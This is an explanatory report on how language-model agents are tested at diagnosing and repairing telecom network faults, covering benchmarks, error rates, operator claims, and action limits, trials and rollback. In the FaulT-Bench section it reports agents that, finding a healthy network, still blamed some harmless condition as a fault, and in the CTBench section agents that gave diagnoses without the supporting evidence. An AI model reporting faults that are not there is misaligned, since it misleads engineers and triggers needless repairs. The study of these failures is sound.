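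In July 2026, AT&T's OTel 2.0 took first place on the Open Telco leaderboard. GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0* gives its overall score as 91.74%, which covers several tests, not just TeleLogs. According to Powell's *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*, the top three models all had extra training on telecom material. AT&T's training data included the industry's standards documents, which some of the tests cover. Knowing the standards is useful, but it is a different skill from finding a fault.

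### Tests in which the agent has to investigate

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from real maintenance cases with equipment from several manufacturers. The agent chooses its own commands and receives outputs that the researchers recorded from real devices. In the 126 diagnosis tasks, it must name the device, the affected part and the cause of every fault.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, got 47.6% of these tasks completely right. It scored higher on partial credit, with 75% for causes and 64% for locations. Partial credit is the number of correct items divided by the number of distinct items in the agent's answer and the true answer combined. An agent that finds only one of a task's two faults gets 50% for causes but fails the task.

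Codex ran only 52% of the commands that the experts' solutions required, and Claude Code, another agent, ran 27%. The scoring counts only one route to the evidence for each task, so an agent that took another sound route scores lower. Even so, Yan and colleagues conclude that agents often reach the right answer without the evidence an operator would need. An engineer would have to repeat the checks before acting on such a diagnosis.

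Recorded outputs, like the replayed drives used to score driving models, can't show what happens after the agent changes something. An emulator shows this because it runs real networking software on virtual devices.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on an emulated network with 150 incidents, running each model twice. GPT-5 detected 89% of the faults, located 69% and found the cause of 55%. It located 97% of link failures, but only 58% of faults in which traffic or programs competed for resources. In those cases it often gave a vague diagnosis such as "transient congestion", although the error counters indicated a specific cause. As the researchers increased the size of the network from about 11 to 101 devices, detection stayed fairly stable, but the agents got worse at locating faults and finding their causes.

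Every incident in that test contained a fault, so an agent that always reported one would have scored 100% for detection. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) added healthy networks. In 72 of its 200 scenarios, the trouble ticket reported a fault that didn't exist. Three agents investigated each scenario three times, and another language model graded their answers.

The agents scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 when tickets were accurate. Their score was barely lower when tickets named the wrong device or cause, because the agents found the real fault when they probed the network. On healthy networks, however, 17% of their answers reported a fault. The agents usually disproved the reported problem but kept looking until they found some harmless condition to blame.

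The researchers then rewrote the 72 false tickets in different styles. The table shows how often an agent reported a fault on a healthy network.

| Style of the false ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, sure of a cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, vague | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Unsure of the cause, no names or addresses to check | 34% | 74% | 45% |

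With the least specific tickets, Claude Code also ran out of turns in 49% of its runs, so it recognised a healthy network in only about 13% of all runs. SADE, which adds troubleshooting guides to the same underlying model, reported the most false faults on ordinary technical tickets. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the guides gave it more possible faults to report.

If 300 of every 1,000 tickets were false, a 17% error rate on those tickets would lead to about 50 needless repairs. The test did not measure this harm because the agents only proposed repairs.

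*NetArena* (2025) includes a fault-repair test in which the agent runs commands on an emulated network. After each command, the emulator shows the agent which connections still fail, and the agent tries again until the network works. This tests repair more directly than asking for a written proposal. On a live network, though, each failed attempt could disconnect customers.

The best published result from a production network comes from Alibaba Cloud. According to Wang and colleagues, its BiAn system correctly located the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents, missing about 16. GPT-5 scored far lower in the emulator, at 69%, but Alibaba designed BiAn for its own network and did not publish the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how their difficulty compares with that of the emulator's tests. BiAn assists engineers, who can reject a wrong answer.

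### What the question sets leave out

TeleLogs supplies all the data an agent needs, but in a real fault, the device with the best evidence may be unreachable. CTBench includes cases like this, where the direct command fails and the agent has to combine indirect clues.

Too much data can be just as harmful. Gajjar and Shah tested an agent that checks radio equipment against the standards. When they put all the logs into the model's input at once, the agent produced no valid answers. Letting it fetch logs as needed restored its accuracy but used 1.6 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Filtering the logs first cut token use by about 81% without losing accuracy.

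CTBench tasks often involve several faults at once. Its published breakdown of fault types suggests an average of about 1.7 causes per diagnosis task. Each TeleLogs question has one symptom and one cause, and Sana and colleagues left multiple causes and real operating data to future work.

Tests cover outdated documentation even less. Each TeleLogs question includes the rules for reading its data, and FaulT-Bench gives the agent an overview of the network before it starts probing. Neither test requires the agent to discover that a document is wrong. An agent that relied on Telstra's incomplete records before the company's 2026 outage could have made the same misjudgement as its engineers. The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) adds that current tests rarely represent changing networks, faults that cross several parts of a network, or real-time limits.

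A question set also gives a wrong answer the same mark as no answer. In a network, a wrong change can cost far more than leaving the fault for an engineer, as the outages at Rogers and Telstra showed. If a correct repair saves B and a wrong one costs C, acting pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

C / (B + C).

If a wrong change costs 19 times what a correct one saves, the agent has to be right 95% of the time to break even. For a command that could stop the whole core network, a mistake may cost thousands of times what a correct command saves.

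### How errors accumulate over ten steps

A diagnosis and repair might take ten steps. If each step is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, or about 60%.

The success rate depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. If they all fell on the same difficult 5% of incidents, 95% of jobs would succeed, even though each step would be no more reliable.

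Checks between steps can raise the 60%. Suppose a check catches a share d of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and allows one retry. If a retry is as reliable as the first attempt, each step succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95.

With d = 0.8, this is 98.8% per step.

| Procedure | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
| One check at the end that catches 80% of failed jobs, then one repeat of the whole job | 79% |
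| A check after each step that catches 80% of errors, then one retry | 89% |
| The same checks, but half of the retries fail | 74% |

A check helps most when it uses evidence that the agent did not produce. In FaulT-Bench, the agents overcame tickets that blamed the wrong device because the network's replies contradicted the ticket. Asking the same model again helps much less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. On TeleLogs, taking the most common of four answers raised the scores of three general reasoning models by only three to five points.

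The check also has to come before the harm. An agent that misreads a log can reread it in a few seconds, but a check after a wrong command can come too late, as it would have at Rogers. False alarms are another problem. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, about four in ten fault-free jobs will be stopped needlessly at least once.

A fixed order of reasoning can also help. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, report that language models often invent facts and reason inconsistently without such structure. Their method sorts the measurements into a standard form, then makes the model follow a set decision path. It improved accuracy and consistency on TeleLogs and one other 5G dataset.

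### What operators say they have gained

Finnish operator Elisa says that AI automation has cut its network incidents by more than 80%, according to Tomás (2026), in *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*. The figure is Elisa's own. "AI automation" can also include fixed rules and narrow forecasting models, so the claim is weak evidence about language-model agents in particular.

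How much customers gained depends on what counts as an incident. If software groups ten related alarms into one ticket, the number of tickets falls by 90% but service stays the same. Fewer incidents could also mean that software repairs small faults before anyone opens a ticket. That would help customers but leave the rare national outage as likely as before. The total hours of service customers lost, counted the same way before and after the change, would be more informative.

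| Company | Claimed result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Elisa | Over 80% fewer network incidents | The operator |
| Verizon | "Significant gains" in throughput and efficiency on a live network | The operator |
| Ethio Telecom | 11% more 4G capacity and 40% higher user throughput at peak hours in early tests | ZTE, the supplier |

The Verizon and Ethio Telecom results, both reported by TelecomTV, come from software that shapes radio coverage, steers traffic or aims radio beams, not from agents that diagnose faults. These companies have good access to the data and may well be right, but they also have an interest in announcing success, and none of the three figures comes from an outside auditor.

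### Limits on changes, small trials and rollback

An operator can limit the harm by restricting what the agent may do. In the emulator that Wang and colleagues built, the developer lists the devices and tools an agent can use, and a software layer enforces the list. It also records every command with its time and reply. The researchers did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevent. They plan to add a tool that checks a proposed repair against a model of the network before the agent applies it.

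*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes a stricter design from Ericsson. The language model only turns a request into a template of goals and limits. A second program weighs the goals against each other, and a third chooses the radio settings. In Ericsson's simulations, this design worked better than the standard method for adapting the radio link.

A wrong goal can still pass through such a design. Before fine-tuning, all templates from Ericsson's language model had a valid format but only 11.3% had the right content, so a format check alone would have accepted every wrong one. Fine-tuning raised the share with the right content to 98%. Limits in the equipment, such as the cap on routes that Rogers had not set, are a useful second barrier because they apply no matter who sends the command.

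A trial on a small part of the network exposes fewer customers to a bad change, but it has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a change breaks one cell in 100 at random, a trial on 50 cells would miss the fault about 60% of the time. Expanding the trial to 300 cells would reduce that to 5%, but would break about three cells. The trial should also include the evening peak, since many faults appear only under load.

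The outages give mixed evidence on whether small trials are safe. Rogers avoided a surge in 2022 by letting phones back onto its network gradually, so acting in stages can work. But AT&T's and Telstra's outages both began with a single piece of equipment and spread. A trial protects the rest of the network only if errors cannot spread beyond the test area. Operators can't easily isolate shared functions such as timing or routing, so they need a laboratory copy or an emulator to test them, and it may lack the condition that causes the failure.

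Automatic rollback restores the previous settings when measurements get worse. It needs a saved copy of those settings, a clear trigger and a connection that still works after the change. In Kumar's simulation of a radio cell, going back to the old model immediately cut the service shortfall by more than half, but doing so after a delay of five control steps cut it by less than 2%. Evidence from real outages is less clear. Rogers had no automatic restoration on its routers, and reviewers of its outage were unsure whether it would have helped.

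The review by Kabeer and colleagues found few published tests on live networks. An operator can test rollback without waiting for a real mistake by making a harmless change in an isolated area, deliberately triggering the alarm and timing the return to normal. The test should include the surge of phones that reconnect afterwards.
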